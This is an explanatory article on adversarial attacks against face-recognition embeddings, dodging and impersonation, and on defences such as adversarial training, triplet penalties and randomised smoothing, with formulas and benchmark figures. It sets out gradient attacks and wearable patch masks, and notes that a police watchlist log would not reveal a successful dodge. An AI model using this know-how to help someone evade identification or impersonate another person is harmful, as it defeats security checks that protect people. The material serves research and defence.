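# Defending face-recognition embeddings against adversarial attacks, and why dodging can still succeed

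## How face recognition compares embeddings, and what the two attacks must achieve

Face recognition systems automatically compare face images to decide whether they show the same person. People use them to unlock phones and approve payments, and police forces use them to look for wanted people in crowds. Most current systems use a deep neural network to turn each photograph of a face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and treat two photographs as the same person if their embeddings are close enough. As with other image models, someone can change the outcome by altering a picture in the right way, sometimes too slightly for the eye to notice. This is called an adversarial attack. The attacker may want the altered face to stop matching its owner, which is called dodging, or to match a chosen other person, which is called impersonation. Researchers have built defences against both,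 and in many of their tests, though not all, the defences work better against impersonation than against dodging.

### From photograph to decision

*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) divides a typical system into the camera, a pre-processing module and the recognition model. The pre-processing module finds the face in the picture and aligns it so that the eyes and mouth always fall in roughly the same place. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, a widely used training method, align each face using five facial points and crop it to 112 × 112 pixels. Their network then turns the crop into an embedding of 512 numbers. During training, the network also has a final layer with one output for each person in the training set. They discard this layer afterwards, so the finished system can embed people who weren't in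 the training set. The system compares the new embedding with one computed earlier from an enrolled image, such as the photograph a phone's owner took when setting up the phone.

Write $f(x)$ for the embedding of an image $x$. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$s(x_1,x_2)=\frac{f(x_1)\cdot f(x_2)}{\|f(x_1)\|\,\|f(x_2)\|}$$

Most systems scale every embedding to length one. Each face is then a point on the surface of a sphere, the denominator equals one, and the similarity is simply the dot product. Other papers report the squared distance between the two points, which carries the same information:

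$$D(x_1,x_2)=\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|^2=1+1-2\,f(x_1)\cdot f(x_2)=2-2s$$

A distance of 0 means identical directions, 2 means a right angle and 4 means opposite directions. The system declares a match when the distance is below a threshold or, equivalently, when the similarity is above a corresponding threshold.

*RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of attacks on face recognition, gives a distance threshold of 1.445 for a model listed as ArcFace-IR. That is a similarity of 1 − 1.445/2, or about 0.28, and an angle of about 74 degrees. This limit is stricter than it sounds, because two random directions in 512 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, and 0.28 is far above what chance would produce. Thresholds also differ between models. Across the open models in the same benchmark, they range from a similarity of about 0.16 to about 0.46. The two commercial services use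 their own scales, with thresholds of 0.326 and 51.23.

Studies also differ in how they choose the threshold. Yang and colleagues use the value that works best on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test set. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021), another benchmark, uses the value at which the system wrongly accepts one in every thousand pairs of strangers. An attack has to cross the threshold chosen for that study, so success rates from different studies are not directly comparable.

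### Verification, identification and the training loss

Verification is a one-to-one check of whether a face belongs to the claimed person. Identification is a one-to-many search for a face among all the enrolled people. Tong and colleagues also distinguish between closed-set and open-set systems. In a closed-set system, everyone who will ever appear is already in the training data, and the network works as an ordinary classifier that picks a name from a fixed list. Verification then amounts to classifying both pictures and checking that the names match. In an open-set system, the people at the camera are new to the network, so the system has to compare embeddings. Practical systems are mostly open-set because a phone maker, for example, cannot retrain its model for every customer.

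How well an embedding separates new people depends on the loss, the quantity that training drives down. With a softmax loss the network learns to name the people in the training set: it keeps one weight vector $W_j$ for each person, and training raises the score $W_y\cdot f(x)$ of the right person above all the others. Deng and colleagues object that this separates the training identities without forcing images of one person into a tight cluster, which is what strangers require. A triplet loss acts on the embedding directly. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, a system from Google, take an anchor image $a$, a second image $p$ of the same person and an image $n$ of someone else, and penalise

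$$\left[\|f(a)-f(p)\|^2-\|f(a)-f(n)\|^2+\alpha\right]_+$$

where the subscript means that negative values count as zero. The penalty disappears once the other person lies further from the anchor than the same person does, by at least the margin $\alpha$, which they set at 0.2.

Angular-margin losses, such as ArcFace, return to classification but make it harder. Once the weight vectors also have length one, the score of the right person is $\cos\theta_y$, where $\theta_y$ is the angle between the face and that person's weight vector. During training, ArcFace replaces this score with $\cos(\theta_y+m)$, where $m$ is 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, so a face must be well inside its own region before the loss becomes small. On LFW, Deng and colleagues found that the average angle between a face and the centre of its identity was 34 degrees with a normalised softmax loss and 28 degrees with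 ArcFace. The triplet loss gave clusters just as tight, at 27 degrees, but the nearest neighbouring identities were only 56 degrees apart, compared with 67 degrees for ArcFace.

That last figure also shows why a search is harder than a single check. Two people picked at random are nearly perpendicular, but the closest of several thousand other people is much nearer than that. A limit of 74 degrees, adequate for random pairs, would leave little room or none in a search through the whole set. (The two angles come from different models, so the comparison is rough.)

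### Two kinds of error

Two images of one person form a genuine pair, and images of two different people form an impostor pair. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor pairs that the system accepts at a given threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine pairs that it rejects at that threshold. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests of commercial algorithms, and its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) gives both rates as functions of the threshold. Schroff and colleagues call the FMR the false accept rate, and their validation rate is one minus the FNMR.

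In an invented example of this trade-off, ten genuine pairs have similarities of 0.82, 0.74, 0.71, 0.66, 0.60, 0.55, 0.48, 0.41, 0.33 and 0.24. Ten impostor pairs have similarities of 0.36, 0.30, 0.22, 0.15, 0.11, 0.06, 0.02, −0.03, −0.07 and −0.12.

| Similarity threshold | FMR | FNMR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.28 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.40 | 0% | 20% |

A higher threshold rejects more impostors but also more genuine users. No threshold avoids both errors here, because one genuine pair (0.24) scores below two of the impostor pairs, and only a better embedding could fix that.

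Real systems do far better than this. Iris ID's algorithm, a middling entrant among the more than 350 in NIST's one-to-one test, had an FNMR of about 1.1% at an FMR of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. But these rates apply to people who aren't trying to deceive the system, so they don't measure how far an attacker can push a score on purpose.

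### The two objectives

Let $x$ be the attacker's own picture, $x'$ the altered version and $x^r$ the reference image with which the system will compare it. Yang and colleagues write both attacks as the same kind of optimisation with opposite signs. For dodging, $x$ and $x^r$ show the same person, and the attacker solves

$$\max_{x'}\; D(x',x^r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x'-x\|_p\le\epsilon$$

For impersonation, $x^r$ shows the victim, and the attacker solves

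$$\min_{x'}\; D(x',x^r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x'-x\|_p\le\epsilon$$

The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed in the test. With a distance threshold $\delta$, dodging succeeds when $D(x',x^r)\ge\delta$, which is a false non-match, and impersonation succeeds when $D(x',x^r)<\delta$, which is a false match. The attack success rate is the share of attacked pairs on which the attack succeeds.

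Closed-set systems need a different formula because they output names. In Tong and colleagues' formulation, the dodging attacker maximises the classifier's loss on the true name, and the impersonator minimises the loss on the victim's name. Successful dodging in a closed-set system always makes the classifier name someone else, since it has to pick a name from its list. In an open-set system, the altered face can match nobody.

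A police watchlist is a natural target for dodging. The Metropolitan Police in London use street cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. In 2026 that list has mostly held between 17,000 and 18,700 people, with a minimum threshold of 0.64, according to *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). The 0.64 should not be read as a cosine similarity, because commercial scales vary so much. If a wanted person dodges successfully, no alert sounds. The force's log records true and false alerts but not listed people whom the cameras missed, so a successful dodge would not appear in it.

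The log's "false alert rate" also differs from the FMR because it is counted per face, not per comparison. At Cricklewood Broadway on 3 August 2026, there was one false alert among about 3,500 faces, recorded in the log as 0.028%. The system compared each face with a list of 18,045 people, making about 63 million comparisons, so the rate per comparison was about one in 63 million.

Impersonation is useful against systems that unlock a door or approve a payment when faces match. NIST lists aircraft boarding and access control as automated uses in which false positives must be rare and a human seldom intervenes. A draft revision of NIST's rules for online logins tightened the permitted FMR from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. Wang and colleagues list experiments that went beyond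 laboratory models, in which people wore adversarial props in front of ordinary phones and the payment app Alipay.

### What the attacker knows and may change

An attacker with full access to the model can solve either problem by following its gradient, which gives the direction in which each pixel should move to change the distance fastest. The basic iterative method starts from the clean picture and repeats

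$$x'_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\!\left(x'_t+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x'} D(x'_t,x^r)\right)$$

Each round moves every pixel by a small step $\eta$ in the direction that helps the attack, then clipping keeps the total change within the budget. An impersonator replaces the plus sign with a minus. Yang and colleagues ran 20 rounds in their tests with full access and report that projected gradient descent (PGD), the method most later papers name, performs about as well.

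An attack is white-box if the attacker can see inside the model and black-box if not. A black-box attacker either queries the system many times or computes the attack on a substitute model and hopes that it carries over, which is called a transferred attack. Tong and colleagues distinguish four levels of knowledge: nothing, the training set only, the network architecture only, or both. Against an undefended closed-set version of FaceNet, dodging with printed-style stickers succeeded in 1% of cases with no knowledge, 1% with the training set, 92% with the architecture and 100% with both. Knowing the architecture helped much less against the largest ArcFace network in the same test, where the sticker attack succeeded in only 8% of cases with the architecture but 95% with full knowledge. A defence may therefore score well only because the attacker in the test knew little about the system.

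Attacks also differ in what the attacker may change. Under the $\ell_\infty$ measure, every pixel may move by at most $\epsilon$. A common budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale, which is hard to see. The $\ell_2$ measure instead limits the combined size of all the changes. Neither measure suits an attacker who can alter only the face. For that case, Tong and colleagues write the altered image as $x+M\delta$, where $\delta$ now stands for the change to the pixels and $M$ is a mask of ones and zeros that marks which pixels may change. The attacker may choose any colour inside the mask. Their masks have the shape of a pair of glasses, of stickers on the cheeks and forehead (about 20% of the picture) or of a cloth face mask.

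In these physically realisable attacks, the experimenter edits a digital image but adds only what a person could wear. In a physical attack, someone makes the object, puts it on and stands in front of a camera. Tong and colleagues treat the digital version as the harder test for a defence, reasoning that printing the object and photographing it can only restrict the attacker further.

Both benchmarks examine adversarial training, a defence that alternates between attacking the training images using the current model and updating the model to assign the attacked images to their correct identities. Tong and colleagues chose it as their representative defence because it scales to large models and had not been defeated by adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

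## Adversarial training of face embeddings: the RobFR measurements

An ordinary face model trains only on clean photographs, so it isn't penalised when small pixel changes alter its output. Adversarial training adds that penalty by training the model on attacked versions of those photographs. Yang and colleagues measured how much this protects face models in the RobFR benchmark, first released in July 2020 under the title *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness on Face Recognition*. They tested dodging and impersonation separately on the same models, so readers can compare how much the defence helps against each.

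### The training loop

During training, a face model is still a closed-set classifier, and each photograph $x$ comes with a label $y$ identifying the person in it. Adversarial training adds an attack before every update. The training program searches for a small change to each photograph in a batch that makes the current model do as badly as possible at predicting $y$. It then holds the altered photographs fixed and adjusts the model's weights so that the model predicts their correct labels. The next batch needs a new search because the weights have changed and the old changes may no longer cause errors.

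Written as a formula, with $\theta$ for all the weights and $L_\theta$ for the training loss, the goal is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L_\theta(x',y)\right]$$

The maximum inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimum outside is the training. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training set. The maximum can't be computed exactly for a deep network, so the program approximates it with a few rounds of PGD. This is the same step-and-clip search as the test-time attack, but it uses the training loss $L_\theta(x',y)$ in place of the distance between two embeddings. Researchers call this procedure PGD-AT. It is slow because each round requires another forward and backward pass through the network. With ten rounds, one update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as an ordinary training update.

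TRADES, a variant from 2019, splits the loss in two. One part is the usual loss on the clean photograph. The other penalises the model when its output for the altered photograph differs from its output for the clean one:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L_\theta(x,y)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big)\right]$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the list of probabilities the model gives to the people in the training set, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such lists differ. The weight $\beta$ sets how much clean accuracy the designer gives up for stability. PGD-AT has no such weight because its standard form trains only on attacked pictures.

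Yang and colleagues trained their robust models on CASIA-WebFace, a public collection of about half a million photographs of some 10,500 people, with a budget $\epsilon$ of 8/255. Their inner attack is untargeted, meaning that it pushes a face away from its correct name, whichever name the model gives instead. In a closed-set system, that is dodging. Training never includes impersonation, which alters one person's face to match a chosen other person's. If the defence protected only against the kind of attack used in training, it should have helped more against dodging than against impersonation.

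A second difference between training and use is that the inner attack works through the final layer, which the designers later discard, whereas a real attacker moves an embedding towards or away from the embedding of another photograph. The people in the test are also new to the model. Any protection learned by classifying people in the training set therefore has to carry over to distances between embeddings of people the model has not seen.

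### How the benchmark measures resistance

The benchmark covers 15 ordinary models and nine with some defence. For pairs of photographs from LFW, Yang and colleagues looked for the smallest change to one picture that makes the attack succeed, and report the median over the pairs. A larger median means a more resistant model. The median is more informative than the success rate at one fixed budget, which is usually near 100% for every undefended model and so doesn't show how they differ.

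The figures below are $\ell_\infty$ perturbation sizes found by the basic iterative method (BIM) with full access to the model. They are measured in steps on the 255-step brightness scale, so a median of 2 means that for half of the pairs the attack succeeded without changing any pixel by more than two steps. Each value is an upper limit, because BIM is an approximate search and a better attack might succeed with a smaller change.

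The results for ArcFace, with the ratios and differences worked out from the published medians, are these:

| Attack on ArcFace | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Ratio (arithmetic) | Difference (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging | 1.72 | 9.89 | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| Impersonation | 1.25 | 11.42 | 9.1 | 10.2 |

Adversarial training made both attacks much harder. An attacker limited to the training budget of eight steps would have beaten the undefended model on well over half of the pairs, but the same method would fail on more than half against the trained model. Training hindered impersonation more than dodging, which made dodging the easier goal. Dodging had needed a change about 38% larger than impersonation before training, whereas impersonation needed one about 15% larger afterwards.

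The ratio of 9.1 somewhat overstates the contrast, because impersonation started from a lower base. In brightness steps, the gains are 10.2 against impersonation and 8.2 against dodging, which is a smaller gap in the same direction. The defence worked against both attacks in this test, but it worked better against impersonation.

### Other losses, and which attack is harder to begin with

For the other margin losses in the benchmark (SphereFace, CosFace and AM-Softmax), impersonation was also the easier attack before adversarial training, and dodging was the easier one after it. All three losses make it harder to classify a face correctly during training. SphereFace multiplies the angle between a face embedding and its identity's weight vector by a factor, while ArcFace adds a constant to the angle. CosFace and AM-Softmax have practically the same formula, which subtracts a constant from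 the cosine of the angle.

Plain softmax, which has no margin, is an exception. Yang and colleagues trained softmax models with both PGD-AT and TRADES, and impersonation remained the easier attack in both cases. Adversarial training alone therefore doesn't produce the reversal. The loss is the obvious candidate for the other factor, though CosFace and AM-Softmax are so alike that the four margin losses amount to about three independent cases. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, a paper on image models in general, had already given some reason to combine margins with adversarial training. It proposes confining the features to a sphere during adversarial training, as margin losses do, and reports that this improves robustness under both PGD-AT and TRADES.

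In RobFR's white-box measurements, impersonation required a smaller change than dodging for 14 of the 15 undefended models. This may be surprising, because impersonation is commonly considered harder. Yang and colleagues remark that it is, and Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*, describe targeted attacks as more complicated than untargeted ones.

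The common view that dodging is easier than impersonation comes from ordinary image classification, where an untargeted attacker can succeed with any wrong label but a targeted attacker needs a particular one. In face verification, both attackers have to move the similarity of two embeddings across the same threshold, so which attack is easier depends mostly on which one starts closer to it. The common view may still be right for transferred attacks, in which the attacker has to reach a specific region of the embedding space without seeing the model. As a general claim about face recognition, it conflicts with the benchmark's own numbers.

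This affects how to read the later claim that defences "fail" against dodging. For the RobFR models trained with margin losses, dodging was the harder attack before adversarial training and the easier one afterwards. Either the training or the way the defended models were tested must have caused that change. If dodging had always been easier, finding it easier on a defended model would tell us little.

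### What the defence costs in accuracy

The adversarially trained models are much worse at recognising unattacked faces. Yang and colleagues report that they are 85.0% to 91.3% accurate on clean LFW pairs, while their undefended counterparts are more than 99% accurate. LFW is an easy test by current standards, and an error rate of roughly one pair in ten would rule a model out for almost any real use.

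Accuracy also doesn't show whether the errors are false matches or false non-matches. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, retested four adversarially trained models from the RobFR software library, all with a 50-layer residual backbone and trained on CASIA-WebFace. They used two thresholds, one that allows an FMR of 0.1% and one that gives the best accuracy on LFW. They also tested a model by Paik and colleagues that has a mathematical guarantee against small changes. That model was trained on different data, so it is a reference point and not a controlled comparison. The FNMRs and accuracies in the table below are calculated from the published acceptance rates. The accuracies assume equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs, as in LFW's official protocol, which has 3,000 of each according to *Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition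 Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024).

| Model | Threshold at 0.1% FMR | FNMR there | Threshold at best accuracy | FMR there | FNMR there | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, ArcFace | 0.590 | 61.1% | 0.357 | 7.2% | 15.8% | 88.5% |
| PGD-AT, CosFace | 0.484 | 71.5% | 0.260 | 9.7% | 16.0% | 87.2% |
| TRADES, ArcFace | 0.918 | 87.2% | 0.785 | 16.6% | 40.5% | about 71% |
| TRADES, CosFace | 0.768 | 48.1% | 0.678 | 8.7% | 11.5% | 89.9% |
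| Paik and colleagues | 0.231 | 16.0% | 0.165 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 95.8% |

Three of the four accuracies fall within the range that Yang and colleagues reported, so the retest broadly confirms that adversarial training lowers accuracy. The TRADES version of ArcFace is far less accurate, either because that model is poor or because the retest's image preparation didn't suit it.

The match thresholds show that the TRADES ArcFace model crowds different people's faces together in its embedding. The ordinary open models that Kim and colleagues used declare a match at a similarity of around 0.2. With the TRADES ArcFace model, one impostor pair in a thousand scores above 0.918, which corresponds to an angle of only about 23 degrees. A threshold high enough to keep strangers out therefore also rejects most genuine users.

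At the 0.1% setting, Kim and colleagues attacked these models with zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), which estimates the gradient using only the model's scores. Over 20,000 rounds, impersonation succeeded in only 1.6% to 3.7% of cases, compared with 25.5% for the model by Paik and colleagues. But at the same setting, the four models reject between 48% and 87% of genuine pairs even without an attack. Someone who wanted to avoid recognition by the PGD-AT ArcFace model would usually succeed with an unaltered photograph. The low impersonation rates are therefore due as much to the threshold as to the training.

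### Is the before-and-after comparison fair?

Dividing 9.89 by 1.72 gives the effect of adversarial training only if the two models are otherwise alike and are tested in the same way. Yang and colleagues do not state the defended models' backbone or thresholds, or how, in computing the medians, they handled pairs that a model misjudged before any attack. Kim and colleagues report the backbone of the models they retested. The thresholds and the handling of misjudged pairs could affect the reversal itself.

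How the benchmark treats misjudged pairs hardly matters for the undefended models, because they misjudge so few. The PGD-AT ArcFace model, at its best-accuracy threshold, already rejects 15.8% of genuine pairs and accepts 7.2% of impostor pairs, so an attacker succeeds on these pairs without changing the image. If the benchmark counted them as successes with zero change, the dodging median would, by calculation, fall at about the 41st percentile of the genuine pairs that the model originally judged correctly, and the impersonation median at about the 46th percentile of the corresponding impostor pairs. Both medians would be lower than for correctly judged pairs alone, and the dodging median would probably drop more. If the benchmark excluded the misjudged pairs, the defended medians would cover only the pairs that the model judged correctly, while the undefended medians would still cover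 almost all pairs.

The threshold has an effect in the same direction. Yang and colleagues generally use the value that gives the best accuracy on LFW, and if they did so here, the retest suggests that it is somewhat strict for ArcFace, with more than twice as many false non-matches as false matches. A strict threshold makes impersonation harder and dodging easier. Lowering it until the two error rates were equal would do the opposite and narrow the gap between 9.89 and 11.42. Whether it would close the gap depends on how quickly the similarity falls as the attack grows, which can't be determined from the medians. The same adjustment could be made for any of the defended models, and a fair test of the reversal would report both attacks at several thresholds.

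The main finding still holds: adversarial training makes both attacks harder. The five- to ninefold increase is far too large to come from the treatment of misjudged pairs. The evidence that resistance increased more against impersonation than against dodging is weaker, because the difference is smaller and, for ArcFace, may be partly due to the position of the threshold.

### Other adversarially trained face models

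The RobFR figures date from 2020–21 and describe one recipe, so they don't settle how much accuracy adversarial training must sacrifice. Some early results looked even worse. *Face-Off* (2020), a paper on altering photographs so that recognition services fail, trained a small face model on 23,435 images of 50 people, with attacked images making up half of the training examples. Top-1 accuracy on attacked images, meaning how often the model's first choice was the right person, rose from 41.5% to 48.6%. Accuracy on clean LFW images fell from 52.6% to 38.0%, a loss about twice as large as the gain. The model was weak from the start because it had so few people to learn from, so the experiment is limited evidence about full-sized systems.

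A year earlier, *Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization* (2019) had reported a much smaller drop in accuracy than RobFR, with its robust models losing only slightly on LFW and on YouTube Faces, a test set of video clips. These models were first trained on MS1M, a set of several million photographs, and then adversarially fine-tuned on a second collection. This may partly explain the smaller drop, because a fine-tuned model can keep much of what it learned from clean faces. The attacks and the training penalty also differed from RobFR's, so the difference in results can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone.

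The 2024 artificial-immune-system paper handles one of RobFR's weak points better, because it retrained competing robust models from scratch on the same dataset as its own. It measures the equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common, under three white-box attacks including PGD. This avoids using a threshold that happens to favour one type of error. However, the equal error rate combines dodging and impersonation into a single number, so the results can't show which of the two a defence handles better.

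The most recent of these models keep almost all of their clean accuracy. In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two existing face models on a mixture of clean faces, faces edited by an image generator, and edited faces with a pixel attack added. The pixel attack had a budget of 24/255, three times that of RobFR, but only two rounds of search. With the threshold set for an FMR of 1%, both models accepted 99.5% of the clean genuine pairs from LFW, up from 99.1% before the training. The test used 216 pairs, so the apparent improvement is a single pair.

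The retest by Kim and colleagues uses a different measure from RobFR's but allows a rough comparison. The PGD-AT ArcFace model accepted 38.9% of genuine pairs at an FMR of 0.1% and 84.2% at an FMR of 7.2%. At an FMR of 1%, its acceptance rate must fall between those two figures, well short of 99.5%. The two studies selected pairs differently, but that difference is hardly enough to explain a gap of at least 15 points.

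Greater robustness may still reduce accuracy on clean faces. Shapira and colleagues tested their models against edited faces, while the RobFR models were tested against a full pixel-level search, and Kilany and Mahfouz warn that adversarially trained models remain vulnerable to kinds of attack not used in training. StyleAT's results show that a face model can go through adversarial training and still recognise clean faces. But StyleAT was tested only on untargeted attacks, so its results can't show whether the training would again have improved defence against impersonation more than against dodging.

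## Defences built into the embedding distance: paired training, triplet penalties and smoothing

Adversarial training on class labels protects embedding distances only indirectly. Several research groups have instead put the distance into the training loss, which lets them train the model against dodging, impersonation or both. Other groups set a mathematical limit on how far a small change to the picture can move the embedding.

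### Hard pairs made with a generator

Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020), in *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations*, trained a model on pairs of faces that differ in identity but in little else. Ordinary pairs of strangers are often too easy to tell apart. If one person looks left and the other right, the network can separate them by pose, even when a patch covers the eyes, so the pair does little to teach it the features that would still identify someone wearing the patch. Researchers call a pair of strangers a hard negative when their embeddings lie close together.

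To make hard negatives, Arvinte and colleagues use an image generator that stores a face as two codes, one for identity and one for everything else, such as pose, hair and background. Each training example has four images. Two are real photographs: $x$ shows person A, and $t$ shows person B. The generator then produces $y$, a reconstruction of $x$, and $u$, which combines A's identity with B's pose, hair and background. With $F$ for the embedding, the loss is

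$$L=\|F(x)-F(y)\|^2+\max\{m-\|F(t)-F(u)\|^2,\;0\}$$

This is a contrastive loss, which treats genuine and impostor pairs separately. It pulls A's photograph towards its reconstruction, and it pushes B away from the generated picture of A until their squared distance reaches the margin $m$, here 10. (Vectors of length one can't be that far apart, but this network scales the weights of its last layer, not the embedding.) Using a second real photograph of A for $y$ made the network overfit quickly, because $u$ was then the only generated image and the network could identify it by its artefacts.

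Adversarial training adds a patch to each real photograph and leaves the generated images unaltered. The patch on $x$ moves it away from $y$, which is dodging, and the patch on $t$ moves it towards $u$, which is impersonation. Each patch is placed at random, and then ten rounds of PGD set its colours, with no limit on how much a pixel inside the patch may change. This model is therefore trained against both goals, while the RobFR models were trained only against untargeted attacks.

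### Results against patches

The test used 64 × 64 pixel pictures of 27 people who were not in the training data. The attacker had full access to the model and could recolour a glasses frame (2.6% of the picture), a small square in the best position found (2.5%) or a band across the eyes (about 10%). For the band, the attacker had to find one pattern that worked for many wearers.

Arvinte and colleagues report impersonation results as the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random genuine pair is closer together than a random impostor pair. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the attacked columns below, the impostor wears the patch. The main competing method is defence against occlusion attacks (DOA), which searches for a damaging patch position during training instead of picking one at random.

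| Training | No attack | Glasses | Square | Eye band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pairs, random patches | 0.978 | 0.868 | 0.850 | 0.893 |
| Generated pairs, no adversarial training | 0.977 | 0.590 | 0.695 | 0.657 |
| Real pairs, random patches | 0.886 | 0.704 | 0.700 | 0.571 |
| Real pairs, DOA with 10 candidate positions | 0.967 | 0.843 | 0.831 | 0.879 |

Hard negatives alone left the model weak against patches, and random patches on real pairs didn't work well either. The combination worked well without reducing accuracy on clean faces. Its lead over DOA is much less certain, at 0.014 to 0.025 on 27 people. Training took 11 hours, compared with 25 for DOA, but the generator needed another 14, so the method saves time only if someone has already trained a generator.

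Part of the robustness comes from two steps at test time rather than from training: averaging over a mirrored copy of the face, and choosing a clear photograph as the reference. Together they raised the glasses result from 0.773 to 0.868. Arvinte and colleagues applied the same steps to the rival methods, so the comparison is fair.

They also tried an adaptive attack that copies the embedding of the generated image $y$ instead of the real target. The result changed only from 0.868 to 0.867, which makes it less likely that the defence merely hides useful gradients from the attacker.

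The defences performed much worse against dodging. At a threshold with what Arvinte and colleagues call a 5% false positive rate, their model detected 25.2% of dodging attempts and DOA detected 19.8%, so about 75% and 80% succeeded. It is unclear which error the 5% refers to, because their detector's positive answer is "different person". They also give no impersonation success rate at that threshold, so how much easier dodging was cannot be determined.

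Their explanation is that a dodger doesn't have to match any particular person. Lack of training against dodging can't be the main reason, because half of the training attack was dodging. But the genuine pairs in training were easy. The model had to keep a patched photograph close to a reconstruction of that same photograph, with the same pose and expression, whereas a real system compares two different photographs. Combining these easy genuine pairs with hard impostor pairs may have favoured protection against impersonation, though no experiment in the paper tests this.

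### Triplet penalties and what they leave unpunished

A triplet penalty compares two distances instead of setting a target for each. In *Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization*, Zhong and Deng fine-tune ArcFace models with such a penalty added to the usual loss. For each source photograph $x^s$ and a photograph $x^t$ of someone else, the program alters the source so that its embedding $E(x')$ moves towards $E(x^t)$. It then penalises

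$$R=\max\{0,\;m+\|E(x')-E(x^s)\|^2-\|E(x')-E(x^t)\|^2\}$$

Reducing this penalty pulls the altered face back towards its own clean version and pushes it away from the other person. Training includes only impersonation attacks. The penalty never compares two different photographs of the same person, so only the ArcFace loss brings those together.

The invented cases below show how the margin works. The embeddings have length one, so each squared distance is two minus twice the similarity.

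| Altered face | Similarity to own clean photo | Similarity to other person | Penalty, $m=0.2$ | Penalty, $m=1.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong impersonation | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Weaker impersonation | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Dodging | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Failed attack | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

For the strong impersonation, the squared distances are 1.0 and 0.4, and the smaller margin gives a penalty of 0.2 + 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.8. If the system accepts similarities above 0.28 and the clean photograph is the enrolled one, the weaker impersonation and the dodging attack both succeed, yet a margin of 0.2 penalises neither. The penalty disappears once the face is more similar to its owner than to the other person by $m/2$, which is only 0.1 here. A face whose embedding is far from everyone's can meet that condition. A margin of 1.4 requires a lead of 0.7 and penalises both attacks.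 The contrastive loss avoids this problem because it keeps pulling a genuine pair together however far away the other person is.

Zhong and Deng used a margin of 0.2 for the model trained on CASIA-WebFace, 1.2 for VGGFace2 (another large face collection) and 1.4 for MS1M. They then used all 13,233 LFW images in attempts to impersonate each of five people, at an FMR of 0.1%. The comparison models were fine-tuned with ordinary adversarial examples added. The figures are impersonation success rates.

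| Training data | Budget | Undefended | Adversarial examples | Triplet penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 5/255 | 100% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| CASIA-WebFace | 10/255 | 100% | 49.5% | 27.4% |
| VGGFace2 | 5/255 | 100% | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| VGGFace2 | 10/255 | 100% | 63.8% | 35.6% |
| MS1M | 5/255 | 100% | 20.1% | 7.9% |
| MS1M | 10/255 | 100% | 62.6% | 61.4% |

Both defences helped a great deal. The triplet penalty usually worked better, though only barely on MS1M at the larger budget. The CASIA-WebFace model did well despite its small margin, so a loss that permits an attack in principle can still produce a model that resists it. However, the attacks tested were fairly weak. By the paper's formula, the attacker had about six rounds of search at the smaller budget and twelve at the larger, and a longer search might succeed more often. Zhong and Deng also didn't test dodging on faces.

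For StyleAT, Shapira and colleagues alter one of two photographs of the same person, then pick the stranger in the batch whose embedding is closest to that of the altered photograph. Their triplet loss pulls the embeddings of the matching pair together and pushes the stranger's away. Their tests included untargeted attacks with full access to the defended model. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) leaves an ArcFace network unchanged and trains a second network to combine several views of a face into one embedding. Its tests cover dodging and impersonation, with and without access to the model.

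### Averaging the embedding over noise

A test can show only that certain attacks failed. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the decision. One way to get such a proof is randomised smoothing: the system adds random noise to the picture many times, embeds every noisy copy and averages the embeddings. With $f$ for the original embedding and $\sigma$ for the strength of the noise, the smoothed embedding is

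$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\,f(x+\varepsilon)$$

Smoothing for ordinary classifiers takes a vote among class labels, which doesn't work for people the model has never seen. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, proved a version for embeddings. If $f$ always has length one, then

$$\|g(x)-g(x')\|_2\le L\,\|x-x'\|_2,\qquad L=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}}\approx\frac{0.8}{\sigma}$$

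Two nearly identical pictures produce nearly the same cloud of noisy copies, so the average embeddings of those copies can't differ much. More noise makes the clouds overlap more, which tightens the limit on this difference, but it also hides more of the picture.

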